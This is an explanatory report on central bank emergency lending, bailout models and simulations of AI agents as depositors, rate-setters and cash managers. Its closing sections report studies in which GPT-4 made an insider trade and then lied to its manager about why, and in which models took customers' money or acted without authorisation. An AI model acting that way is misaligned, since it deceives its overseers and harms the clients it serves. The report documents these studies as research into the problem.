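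If one depositor thinks the other will run with probability q, waiting is worth 110 − 90q on average and running is worth 100 − 40q. Running is better when q is above 0.2, so even a false rumour can cause a run if it makes each depositor think there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other will run.

A credible promise of a central bank loan prevents the run. If one depositor runs, the bank borrows 100, keeps its assets and later collects 220. After repaying the 100 it has 120, which covers the other depositor's 110 and up to 10 in interest. A depositor gets 110 by waiting, whatever the other does, and only 100 by running. So neither runs, and the central bank never has to make the loan.

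Now suppose the borrowers will repay only 150. If both depositors wait, each gets 75, while one who runs alone gets 100. Each does better by running, whatever the other does, so running is a sensible response to real losses. If one runs and the central bank lends the bank 100 to pay that depositor, with the bank's assets as collateral, the central bank takes the first 100 of the 150. The depositor who waited gets 50 instead of 75. If both run, the central bank lends 200 and gets back only 150.

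The promise to lend costs nothing if the bank's assets are worth comfortably more than the 200 it owes, but if they are worth less, the loan helps whoever withdraws their money first. On the night they must decide, officials may know only that the assets are worth somewhere between 190 and 210.

### Bagehot's rule

In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot gave the classic advice that in a panic, the central bank should lend freely, on good collateral, at a high rate. He was writing after the panic of 1866, when the Bank of England refused to save Overend, Gurney, a large London finance house, but lent heavily to others. Lending freely convinces depositors that they will get their money. Requiring good collateral protects the central bank and excludes borrowers without sound assets. The high rate discourages banks that could borrow elsewhere and encourages the rest to repay soon.

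The rule leaves open how to value the collateral. A lender usually applies a haircut, a percentage it takes off the collateral's value as a safety margin. Suppose a bank has to pay out 80 and offers bonds that would sell for 95 in normal times but only 80 tonight. With a 10 percent haircut, the central bank lends 85.5 if it uses the normal price, and the bank survives, but it lends only 72 if it uses tonight's price, and the bank fails.

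Bagehot wanted central banks to lend against whatever was good security in ordinary times. That works when panic alone has pushed the price down. SVB's bonds had fallen because interest rates had risen, so calming depositors would not have restored their price. In March 2023 the Fed opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent the full face value of government-backed bonds for up to a year, with almost no penalty rate. Lending more than the bonds' market value is hard to reconcile with Bagehot, but the program helped to end the run on other banks.

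High rates also add to a struggling bank's costs, and paying them makes the bank look desperate. Bankers call this stigma, and it leads some banks to put off borrowing until it is too late.

A central bank that takes good collateral can lend without deciding whether the borrower is solvent, because it will get its money back either way. If the borrower later fails, the depositors who had not yet withdrawn their money, or the guarantor who insures them, bear the loss, as in the example with assets of 150. A computer could apply Bagehot's three conditions in seconds once someone had valued the assets and decided who should bear the risk of that loss.

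### What happens when people know the policy

Moral hazard begins with ordinary cost-cutting. Suppose a bank keeps $10 billion in cash in case of a run and could earn 2 percentage points more by lending it out. Holding the cash therefore costs the bank $200 million a year in lost income. Once its managers are sure the central bank would lend it $10 billion in any panic, they have a reason to lend the cash out, which makes the bank more likely to need the loan.

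Known lending terms also attract banks that aren't in trouble. By late 2023, banks could borrow from the Fed's new programme at a lower rate than the Fed paid on their deposits there. Borrowing rose by roughly half between November and January, when the Fed raised the programme's lending rate. Banks found this profit without AI, but software could find less obvious ones.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out a related difficulty, now known as the Lucas critique. Statistical patterns depend on what people expect the authority to do, so a pattern measured under one policy may disappear under another. A model trained on runs from before a lending facility existed would predict too many runs afterwards.

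Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the mid-1970s, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. If a central bank lent automatically whenever a bank lost 10 percent of its deposits in a day, a bank that had lost 9 percent could qualify by asking a friendly customer to withdraw some money temporarily. Jon Danielsson, an economist who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, expects AI to make this problem worse. Danielsson (2026) notes in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for individual banks are public and change slowly, so software can search for a portfolio that passes a stress test without reducing its risk.

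Time inconsistency means that the best promise to make today is one the authority will want to break later. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem using the example of a flood plain. A government does best by announcing that it will never build flood defences there, so that nobody moves in. But if people build houses there anyway, the government will build the defences.

Bank rescues have the same structure. Suppose a failure costs the public 30 and a rescue costs 10. If banks expect no rescue, they are careful, and 1 percent of them fail each year. If they expect one, 5 percent get into trouble. The average yearly cost per bank is 0.3 (1 percent of 30) if banks believe a promise never to rescue them, and 0.5 (5 percent of 10) if they expect rescues and get them. But when a bank is about to fail, rescuing it is cheaper, so the authority does. Banks foresee this, so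 the yearly cost is 0.5.

Supporters of delegation can argue that a machine that cannot make exceptions would make the promise to refuse help believable. But someone can always switch the machine off, and that person faces the same choice between 10 and 30. The Swiss authorities set aside a detailed plan for Credit Suisse in a single weekend. A promise to refuse help is only as strong as the obstacles to changing it, which are mostly legal and political. After 2008, Congress banned the Fed from making emergency loans designed for a single firm. That ban probably constrains the Fed more than any software it could install and remove by itself.

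### Commitment, vagueness and a system that outsiders can probe

A central bank must convince banks and their depositors that it will lend in a panic, but it must also convince reckless banks that it will refuse them. It could keep both promises by lending only to solvent banks, if it could reliably tell a barely solvent bank from a barely insolvent one. Since it often can't, many central bankers have preferred to stay vague about whom they would help, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. Banks should then hold more cash because they can't count on a loan.

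But depositors are also unsure whether the central bank will lend. In the two-depositor bank, let L be the chance that it does. If the other depositor runs, waiting is worth 110L + 20(1 − L) and running is worth 100L + 60(1 − L), so waiting is better only if L is above 0.8. A 50 percent chance of lending might keep the bank's managers careful, but a panic is still possible. Raising the chance to 90 percent prevents the panic, but then the managers have little to fear.

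Authorities can avoid part of this trade-off by treating depositors differently from shareholders and managers. Danielsson (2026) points out in *The global financial system in 2026* that at SVB they protected all depositors but wiped out the shareholders and removed the managers. Managers who expect this treatment have a reason to be careful even if their depositors are certain of being paid.

An AI system would make vagueness harder to maintain. Investors can study officials' speeches, but they see how officials decide only once per crisis, whereas a firm with a copy of the system could test it thousands of times. Suppose the system lends once a bond's price has fallen by some secret amount between 0 and 30 percent. The firm could try invented crises, halving the range each time, and after ten tries it would know the threshold to within 0.03 percentage points. It might not need an exact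 copy. Danielsson expects most authorities to end up using the same few commercial models as the firms they supervise. The authority's instructions and confidential data would differ, so a firm's own version would be an imperfect guide, but probably a better one than old speeches.

This openness is useful to an authority that wants to commit itself, because firms can check what the system would do instead of relying on a governor's word. An authority that wants to preserve some vagueness could let the system decide partly at random, so that firms querying it repeatedly would learn the odds but not the outcome of the next case. However, officials would have trouble explaining to a failed bank's customers that the decision was partly random. An authority that delegates lending to a system others can copy or query should assume that it has published a rule, and may as well write that rule in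 a form people can read.

### The argument from speed

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that emergency lending has to become automatic because crises will become too fast for people. When a shock hits, they write, a bank can stay (hold its positions or even buy what others are selling) or run (sell risky assets and withdraw funding). It should stay if the shock will pass and run if it will become a crisis. The first bank to run gets the best price, and the last may go bankrupt.

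When the American investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold their positions early and lost little, according to Danielsson's slides, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were late and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

AI already helps many banks manage cash. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that if such systems at many banks reach the same conclusion at once, a crisis that used to take days or weeks will take minutes or hours. The systems are likely to agree because a handful of companies supply the models, which train on similar data. When the systems conclude that a shock will pass, they absorb it, so ordinary days become calmer but the rare bad day becomes worse. They will also take the expected official response into account. If help will probably come too late, as when a loan reaches the two-depositor bank after one depositor has left,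 withdrawing money at once makes more sense.

This argument is plausible, but little of it rests on observation. No one has yet documented a bank run led by AI systems outside simulations, and the run on SVB happened without them. Financial markets provide better precedents, such as 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within about half an hour.

A timescale of minutes is more realistic for bond and share markets than for deposits, at least until round-the-clock instant payments carry very large sums. Deposits have to leave through payment systems, many of which central banks run and can monitor. At SVB, the regulator closed the bank before the last morning's withdrawal requests went through.

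The authorities may also be quicker than the argument assumes. In Danielsson's timeline, software reacts within seconds, firms withdraw funding within hours, and the authorities respond in days to weeks. In March 2023 they responded in two days, but those days were a weekend. A run that began on a Tuesday morning would have left them much less time.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, accept that AI could speed up runs but think adjusting existing tools is "likely sufficient". They suggest reviewing how much banks must hold in liquid assets, meaning cash and assets that are easy to sell. International rules generally assume that 40 percent of companies' uninsured deposits leave in a month of stress, unless the companies need the accounts for payments and similar services. A bank with $100 billion of such deposits therefore needs $40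 billion of liquid assets. Regulators could raise the percentage or shorten the one-month period without using AI themselves. Cecchetti and colleagues add that some dangers, such as dependence on a few AI suppliers, may require changes beyond these rules.

### Loans that start automatically

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that requiring a person to approve each loan may be too slow and may even do harm, because firms that expect a delay will run sooner. They propose lending facilities that open automatically when market indicators cross preset levels. These would provide cash or securities, perhaps also to large non-bank firms, against collateral and haircuts agreed in advance. In an earlier column, *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024), they wrote that such rules could prevent some runs.

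That second claim fits the two-depositor game. It also avoids the problem in Linda Schilling's model, where depositors rush to withdraw before the authority freezes the bank. If reaching the threshold triggers a loan instead of a freeze, waiting becomes safer as the threshold gets closer.

This design doesn't need AI. A central bank could write, "If the price of the ten-year government bond falls more than 4 percent in a day, we will lend for seven days against these bonds, with a 3 percent haircut, at one percentage point above our policy rate." A programmer could implement that rule in an afternoon, and every bank could read it.

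Often the central bank does not need a trigger. If a facility lends every day at 6 percent while other lenders charge 5 percent, no sensible bank uses it. When other lenders ask for 9 percent in a panic, banks borrow from the facility without anyone having declared an emergency. Because the high rate keeps banks away until other lenders charge more, the central bank does not have to guess in advance which indicator will matter. The Fed's discount window works roughly like this. It did not save SVB, because the bank had not put enough collateral in place, and a trigger would have failed for the same reason.

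Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed a solution in 2016. Each bank would agree with the central bank, in calm times, how much it could borrow against each asset. Its cash plus these agreed loans would have to cover all the funding that could leave within a year. The simple bank from the first section has $10 in cash, $90 in loans and $92 in deposits. With a 40 percent haircut, it could borrow $54 against its loans, so it would have $64 to cover $92 of deposits. It would need to replace $28 of deposits with equity or long-term debt, or hold safer assets. This would make bank lending more expensive, but nobody would have to value a bank's loans in a hurry during a crisis, and depositors would know before any panic that the money was there. AI could help with the valuations, which staff would have months to check.

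Triggers are still useful in markets where a sudden fall in prices causes further falls. Cecchetti and colleagues want authorities to re-examine circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. American share trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020. A needless halt or one-week loan against government bonds does little harm, but the state may never recover the money it spends on an automatic guarantee or capital injection.

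A trigger also provides no test of whether the borrower is solvent. This is a problem when the trigger is tied to one bank's deposits, but facilities that lend to the whole market against safe bonds largely avoid it.

### An authority's own AI, and links to firms' systems

Besides simple triggers, Danielsson and Uthemann propose a strategic AI facility, a central bank system that would monitor for weaknesses in real time. When trouble started, it would simulate possible interventions and carry out the best one, either by itself or under human supervision. Several authorities would train the system together through federated learning, in which each trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting numerical weights. Danielsson and Uthemann think these weights would reveal little about the confidential data behind them. That may be too optimistic, since in 2019 Ligeng Zhu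 and colleagues reconstructed training data from the updates that participants share in some forms of federated learning.

Unlike a fixed trigger, such a system could respond to a crisis that nobody had anticipated. In 2008 the trouble moved from mortgage bonds to investment banks, an insurer and money-market funds within a few weeks, and a trigger on any one of them would have missed the others. But Danielsson warns in his own slides that "when AI is needed the most, it knows the least", because nobody knows beforehand how officials and firms will react in an extreme event. If he is right, the AI's choice deserves the least trust in unusual crises, which are also where a simple rule helps least. He and Uthemann still consider acting late the greater risk. Whether it is depends heavily on what the system may do without approval, since lending more against collateral it already accepts is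 a much smaller step than choosing which firm to save.

Writing for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) is more cautious. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, he says that he wants stress tests to capture the speed of AI-driven decisions, and that AI should support supervisors' judgement without replacing it.

To know how firms would react, the authority would need to ask them, so Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking its system directly to theirs. It could then query, for example, whether a firm would sell a bond that fell by 10 percent. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson compares the idea to an exercise that the Bank of England completed in 2024, in which banks, insurers and funds worked through a hypothetical market shock and could adjust their responses as it developed. The exercise took more than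 a year and showed, among other things, that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make. With direct links, an authority could check for such mismatches every week.

The answers would be less reliable in a real crisis. A firm could adjust its system to give the regulator reassuring answers, or its staff could overrule the system once their own jobs were at risk. The questions also give away information. If the central bank asks forty firms what they would do if a certain bank failed, they will all want to reduce their exposure to that bank. These links seem most useful in quiet periods, when the regulator can hide its real concerns among many invented scenarios. During a run, a data feed of each bank's cash, queued payments and available collateral would probably help more, and it needs no AI on either side.

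### An attempt to compute a bailout

Simple triggers can open a lending facility, but a rescue with public capital involves choosing which banks to save, when, and with how much money. Petrone, Rodosthenous and Latora (2022), in *An AI approach for managing financial systemic risk via bank bailouts*, published in *Nature Communications*, tried to calculate the answer. They describe a crisis as a Markov decision process, a model in which someone observes a situation and chooses an action, and the two together determine the odds of what happens next. It has four parts:

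- The state includes each bank's assets, capital and chance of failure, its loans to other banks, the public money already in it, and the time left until the crisis ends.
- The action is the amount of capital the government puts into each bank at that step.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another, depending on which banks fail.
- The objective is the smallest expected loss to taxpayers before the crisis ends.

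To get the transition probabilities, the model treats each bank's assets as fluctuating at random and calculates the chance that they fall below what the bank owes. More capital lowers that chance. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose capital, which makes them more likely to fail at the next step. Each failure costs taxpayers

loss = α × the bank's assets + public money already invested in it,

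where α is the share of a failed bank's assets that taxpayers end up paying for. Because the government buys shares, which rank last, the model assumes that it loses its whole investment if the bank fails.

The program starts at the end of the crisis, when no further losses can occur, and works backwards to find the best action at each earlier step. A real network has far too many possible states to list, so the program uses AI to learn an approximation from a sample of them.

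A version with one bank and one step illustrates the trade-off. The bank has assets of 100 and a 1 percent chance of failing, and an injection of 2 cuts that chance to 0.1 percent.

- Without the injection, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100α, or α.
- With it, the expected loss is 0.001 × (102α + 2), or 0.102α + 0.002.

The injection is better if α is above about 0.0022, or 22 cents per $100 of assets. If half of the bank's capital is already public money, doing nothing costs α + 0.005 and the injection costs 0.102α + 0.0025. The injection is then better even if α is zero, because it protects the public money already in the bank.

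Petrone and colleagues found both effects on a larger scale, using data for 35 large European banks at the end of 2014, with seven steps to the end of the crisis. Only two banks counted as risky at the start, BFA in Spain and Monte dei Paschi di Siena in Italy. At an α of about 0.00079, or 8 cents per $100 of assets, the government's best action switched abruptly from doing nothing to injecting 3 percent of each risky bank's assets, the most the program could choose. When the researchers halved every bank's capital, the threshold fell to about 0.0005 and the best injection to 1.5 percent. Small injections of 0.5 percent usually did worst, since they put public money at risk without making the bank safe.

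In a test on ten invented banks, investing in a well-connected bank was better than investing the same amount in an isolated one. But if the government already owned a small stake in the isolated bank, its best choice was to invest much more in that bank. Petrone and colleagues warn that this would encourage rescued banks to take more risk.

The researchers present their results as illustrations and say that a central bank would have to calibrate the model with confidential data. For example, they had to reconstruct the loans between banks from each bank's totals and treat the EU as having a single government.

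### What the objective leaves out

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on α, which the researchers chose. The FDIC expects its losses on the banks that failed in 2024 to equal 13 percent of their assets, more than 150 times the European threshold. At loss rates like that, the model would nearly always favour a rescue. But the FDIC recovers its losses from other banks, and European law now makes shareholders and many creditors pay before the public does. If only taxpayers' money counts, α could be close to zero for the same bank, so the choice of which losses to include largely determines whether to rescue it.

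Taxpayers also lose in ways that do not appear in a rescue budget. After a large bank fails, firms may lose their credit lines, workers may lose their jobs and the government may collect less tax. Petrone and colleagues deliberately limited the objective to taxpayers' direct losses during the crisis. They also assumed the government could later sell its shares for about what it had paid. But by their account, the British government bought £45.5 billion of shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and 2009, and official forecasters put the eventual cost to taxpayers at around £27 billion.

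The model has no depositors who might panic, so it cannot represent the kind of run that a loan would stop. Its government can only invest or do nothing, but in practice a government could also lend, guarantee debts, find a buyer or close the bank. The model also keeps the riskiness of each bank's assets constant, even though banks that expect further rescues would probably take more risk. The Lucas critique applies here too, and it affects the odds on which every recommendation depends.

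A program that minimises losses over seven steps does not count any harm its rescues may cause after the seventh. Danielsson compares rescuing every bank in trouble to putting out every forest fire, which lets brush build up until a fire is too big to stop. Rescues also use up money and credibility that a government may need in a later, worse crisis.

Researchers could add these costs to the objective, but the answer would then depend on the weights. Take these invented figures:

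| | Rescue | Closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to public funds | 10 | 4 |
| Lost output | 5 | 20 |
| Damage from extra risk-taking later | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 24 |

Closure costs slightly less than rescue. If later risk-taking is given half as much weight, rescue costs 21 and becomes the better choice. Economists can estimate the first two rows within a wide range, but their estimates for the third are little more than informed guesses. How much weight to give the third row is a political question.

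If the weights were published, a bank that knew the program favoured well-connected banks would have a reason to borrow from more banks, which would make its failure more dangerous. Simpler methods have the same flaw. *Optimal Systemic Risk Bailout* (2022), which proposes a neural network for bailout decisions, describes an earlier approach that ranks banks by importance and rescues the most important first. This approach needs almost no computing, but it also rewards banks for becoming important.

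A model like this could still help the people deciding if it showed how the best action changes as α rises. Officials who wanted a rescue would then have to say how large a loss they expected from a failure and who they thought would pay for it.

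## How AI systems behave when given financial decisions

No authority has announced that it lets an AI system close or rescue a bank, so the evidence on how one might behave comes from simulations. Researchers have put AI systems in the roles of fund investors, bank depositors, members of a rate-setting committee, a bank's cash manager and a share trader. Investors and depositors are the people an authority has to deal with during a run on a fund or bank, while the rate-setters and the cash manager do work closer to the authority's own.

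### Learning from one bad outcome

Some trading software learns by trial and error, and Q-learning is a simple method of this kind. The program stores a number, Q, for each action it can take in each situation. Q is its estimate of what the action pays. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, the program updates the estimate:

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q).

The learning rate, a, lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The program usually picks the action with the higher Q, but early in training it often picks at random so that it tries both.

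Suppose staying invested pays 10 nine times in ten and −50 the tenth time, while leaving always pays 0. Staying is the better choice because it pays 4 on average. A program with a learning rate of 0.5 has correctly learned this average, but one loss of 50 changes its estimate to 4 + 0.5 × (−50 − 4) = −23. Leaving now looks better, so a program that always picks the option with the higher estimate never stays again. It therefore never gets the two ordinary payoffs of 10 that would raise the estimate back to 1.75. Even with a learning rate of 0.1, one loss takes the estimate from 4 to −1.4, which is low enough to make the program leave.

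Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

### Investors who can run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the ECB, tested AI investors in a game that resembles a bank run. A mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose to redeem their share today or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays

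2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1 and W is the number of investors who redeem. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Below θ = 0.5 it is always better to redeem, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, as it did for the two depositors in the previous section.

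In the first version of the game, the fund always pays. The Q-learning investors all redeemed when θ was below 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. This is the best strategy for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by coin toss.

In the second version, the fund pays investors who stay as if θ were 1 with probability θ, and otherwise pays them nothing. Their average payoff is the same as before, so in theory nothing should change. But the Q-learning investors now redeemed together until θ reached about 0.85. At θ = 0.8, they would have earned 1.6 on average by all staying, and they took 1 instead. Anand and colleagues ran 25 rounds of training with 500,000 episodes each and a learning rate of 0.1. They then varied the game to find the cause:

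| Version of the game | θ at which investors switch to staying |
| --- | --- |
| The fund never defaults | 0.56 |
| A default pays nothing | About 0.85 |
| A default pays nothing, all investors can redeem and the fund can run out of cash | About 0.95 |
| A default pays 0.75, with the same average return | About 0.65 |

The switching point moved with the size of the worst loss even when the average return stayed the same, as the hot stove effect predicts. At θ = 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and then drifted back to redeeming. Slower learning only delayed this drift, and the slowest learners were still staying when training ended. Investors who kept experimenting would see enough good outcomes to correct the error, but Anand and colleagues think this is unrealistic because experimenting costs money.

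An authority would face a similar problem if it trained such a system on the results of its own emergency loans. The system would record a loss whenever a borrower failed to repay. If it counted only the authority's money, it would record no loss when it refused a loan, even if the refusal ruined a sound bank. After a few losses it might stop lending and so stop collecting evidence that most loans are repaid. The authority could not let the system experiment by granting or refusing rescues at random, so it would have to train it in a simulator. The results would depend on how well the simulator represented depositors.

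### Language models in the same game

Anand and colleagues gave the same choices to DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the 30 investors was a separate request to the model, and the researchers ran three rounds. The language-model investors all redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above about 0.77. The chance of default made almost no difference to their decisions, because they compared average payoffs instead of learning from losses.

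Between those two values, some investors redeemed and others stayed, even though they all received the same prompt and the researchers had set the model's randomness to the minimum. They differed in their assumptions about one another, not in their arithmetic. At θ = 0.6, for example, the investors correctly worked out that staying stops being worthwhile once 20 others redeem. Investors stayed if they assumed that everyone would settle on the outcome best for the group, and redeemed if they assumed that the others would play safe, gave even odds, or prepared for the worst.

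Another language model sorted the written reasoning into these groups, and such reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what produced a model's answer. But there is a good theoretical reason for the disagreement, because in this range the game has two stable outcomes and nothing in the prompt favours either. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for the ECB by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), treats the variation as a consequence of the problem itself. If that is right, a more capable model would not necessarily be more predictable.

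The results changed when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All of them reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and their choices closely matched the theory. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

### When each withdrawal makes the next more likely

The investors in that game choose only once, whereas depositors in a real bank run can see the damage that earlier withdrawals have done. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates this with fifteen depositors over twelve rounds. The bank pays withdrawals from its cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. The depositors cannot communicate, and they see the bank's condition one round late. The study tested seven models from six families, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, with five simulations per model.

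The bank failed in 77 percent of the runs, although it would have survived if depositors had stayed. With four of the seven models, it failed in every run. In a second game, eight lenders decided in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower, and the borrower defaulted in 83 percent of runs. In a third, fifteen backers had to commit money before a project could start. Waiting did little immediate damage in this game, and only 23 percent of the projects failed to start.

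The 77 percent figure is weak evidence of how often real banks would fail. Fu and colleagues deliberately set the simulated bank's finances so that either outcome was possible, and the bank had no deposit insurance and no central bank to borrow from. The method may also have added withdrawals, because each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing and the simulator drew the action at random. If every depositor gave only a 5 percent chance each round, about seven of the fifteen would still have left by the end of round twelve, whereas a model that had to choose between staying and withdrawing might have stayed every time.

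Comparing the arrangements is more useful, since the bank's finances were the same in each. When depositors could form a group whose members promised not to withdraw, the failure rate fell from 77 to 26 percent. Promises also helped when the bank asked for them, whether or not it paid for them, and unpaid promises worked best in the lending game. In the successful trials, many participants committed early, before withdrawals began to prompt more withdrawals. This supports the case for emergency lending on terms that an authority announces in advance, though the researchers did not test a central bank loan.

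### A simulated rate-setting committee

Officials have set interest rates many times, so researchers can check simulations of these decisions against a long record. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulated the July 2025 meeting of the Fed's rate-setting committee. Each of its twelve agents, built on OpenAI's GPT models, received economic data and one voting member's biography, past positions and recent speeches. The agents then debated and voted.

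The Fed's target range was 4.25 to 4.50 percent. The simulated committee unanimously chose 4.42 percent, which meant no change. The real committee also left the range unchanged, but two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a cut.

Kazinnik and Sinclair then added political pressure for lower rates. The average result hardly changed, at 4.38 percent, but the agent playing Waller dissented in 88 percent of the simulated meetings. This is weak evidence about how language models respond to pressure, because the researchers had written into the scenario that Waller was the most likely next chair and that favouring low rates would help his career. In a statistical voting model with the same starting opinions but no debate, there was dissent in 61 percent of meetings.

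A much broader test followed. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in the July 2026 version of *FOMC In Silico*, used GPT-4o for the debate and compared its results with 218 meetings since 2000:

| | Simulated committee | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, all meetings | 0.083 percentage points | |
| Right about a rise, cut or no change | 91% | 66% if the answer is always "no change" |
| Average error, 74 meetings at which the Fed moved | 0.128 points | 0.35 for a simple Taylor rule |
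| Right direction at those 74 meetings | 92% | 66% for the Taylor rule |

GPT-4o's average error was almost the same before and after October 2023, when its training data end (0.082 and 0.091 points). This suggests that memory doesn't explain the results, although the model could recall many of these decisions when asked directly. The largest errors came at well-known emergency meetings, whose outcomes it could also recall.

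That is reassuring about memorisation, but the simulation was least accurate in emergencies, which is a bad sign for using it in a crisis. The score also measures how closely the system imitates officials, so the simulated committee could not have outscored the real one even by making wiser decisions. The agents also worked from officials' recent speeches, which often signal what the speaker will do. An authority that replaced its officials would no longer have those speeches.

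*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accuracy for another simulated committee, 93.75 percent for 2023 and 2024, which equals 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. The Fed left rates unchanged at nine of the 16 and held no emergency meetings in either year.

Supporters of delegation value software partly because politicians cannot threaten its career. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested political pressure on a simulated rate-setting committee of AI agents. When the president demanded a particular rate from the chair alone, the demand had no effect because the other members outvoted the chair. When he made the demand in public, the members' own preferred rates moved by about a tenth of what he asked. These agents were imitating people who care about political pressure. A system with other instructions might ignore the demand, but it would still be exposed to it if it read the news.

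Changing the committee's members had a far larger effect. In a scenario of high inflation and weak growth, replacing four of the twelve members with past officials who had favoured high rates changed the year-end rate by 1.68 percentage points. The underlying model stayed the same, and only the descriptions of the members changed. Whoever wrote the instructions for a delegated system would therefore hold much of the power that now belongs to those who appoint officials.

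### An AI agent as cash manager

Banks send each other large payments through systems that central banks usually run. A bank's cash manager decides how much money to set aside for the day and which payments to send first. Setting aside too much is expensive, but too little delays payments that other banks may be counting on. In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model three such problems, ten times each.

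In the first problem, the bank has $10, two $1 payments waiting and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model held back the two small payments in all ten runs. It did the same when the researchers replaced "urgent" with words such as "important", or changed the amounts to thousands, millions or billions. When they varied the chance of the urgent payment, the model held back the small payments in every run at every value tested from 50 percent down to 1 percent, and in seven of ten runs at 0.1 percent.

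Holding back the small payments because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of an urgent one makes sense only if missing the urgent payment would cost about a thousand times as much as delaying the others. Aldasoro and Desai see the model's decision to hold them back as prudent. The prompt gave no costs, though, so the model's answer was very consistent but not clearly right.

In the second problem, the bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 now and a 50 percent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment later. In nine runs out of ten, the model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 one. Sending the $2 payment instead would have settled more without making a shortage any more likely. If the incoming $2 arrived, the bank would still have exactly $10, and if it didn't, the bank would be short of $10 whichever payment it sent. The researchers acknowledge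 that the model's choice was not fully optimal.

In the third problem, the model had to choose how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5 percent, given the odds of two incoming payments of $5 and an urgent outgoing payment of $10. It chose $5 in eight of ten runs. That is the best amount based on the figures in the prompt, with an expected cost of about 8 cents, compared with 15 cents for setting aside $10 and at least 20 cents for setting aside nothing.

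However, the published summary of the model's reasoning contains a mistake. It gives the chance of having to borrow as 0.045 percent, counting only the case in which both incoming payments fail. One missing payment would be enough to leave the bank short if an urgent payment also came due, and the chance of that is about 1.8 percent, forty times higher. The error did not affect the recommendation here because the best amount was the same either way. It could have mattered if incoming payments had been less reliable, and someone who checked only the recommended amount would not have noticed it.

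The researchers also had ChatGPT's agent mode complete an online form with similar questions. One question described a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million and suddenly orders several transfers of $50 million. The agent tended to refer suspicious cases like this to a person, which is encouraging, although the form listed referral as an option.

Aldasoro and Desai tested one agent at a time and did not give human cash managers the same exercise. If every bank used an agent that held back payments to guard against an unlikely event, each bank would be waiting for money that the others were holding back. A central bank would want to test many agents together before letting them operate in a payment system.

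### A trade that the model concealed

Unlike the systems described so far, GPT-4 had a reason to hide something in a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, GPT-4 traded shares for an invented company. Managers warned that the company needed better results, and the model searched for good trades but found none. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

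In roughly three quarters of the runs, GPT-4 made the trade anyway. It then usually gave its manager another reason for the trade, such as market trends. Nobody had told it to break the rules or lie. The researchers had designed the scenario to create pressure, though, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later tests found related behaviour. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Claudia Biancotti and colleagues asked several language models to act as the head of a financial firm that could use customers' money to cover its debts. They reported that the models differed widely in how often they took the money, and that the likely profit and the strictness of regulation affected the choice. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had done things they were not authorised to do.

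Repeating the 2023 test on a current model would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. The experiment is famous, so newer models' training data probably includes descriptions of it, and a model that refuses the trade may have recognised the test. An authority would need new, unpublished scenarios. It would also need its own log of the information a system had used, because the system's stated reasons could be false.

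### How far ten matching answers can be trusted

An authority that delegates a decision needs to know how often the system would answer the same case differently. Most of these experiments are too small to show this. If a system deviates from its usual answer a quarter of the time, a set of ten runs will still show no deviation about one time in eighteen. To be 95 percent confident that it deviates in less than 1 percent of cases, a tester needs about 300 runs without a single deviation. Running a language model that many times costs little, though it would be impossible with a committee of officials, so there is no good reason to stop at ten.

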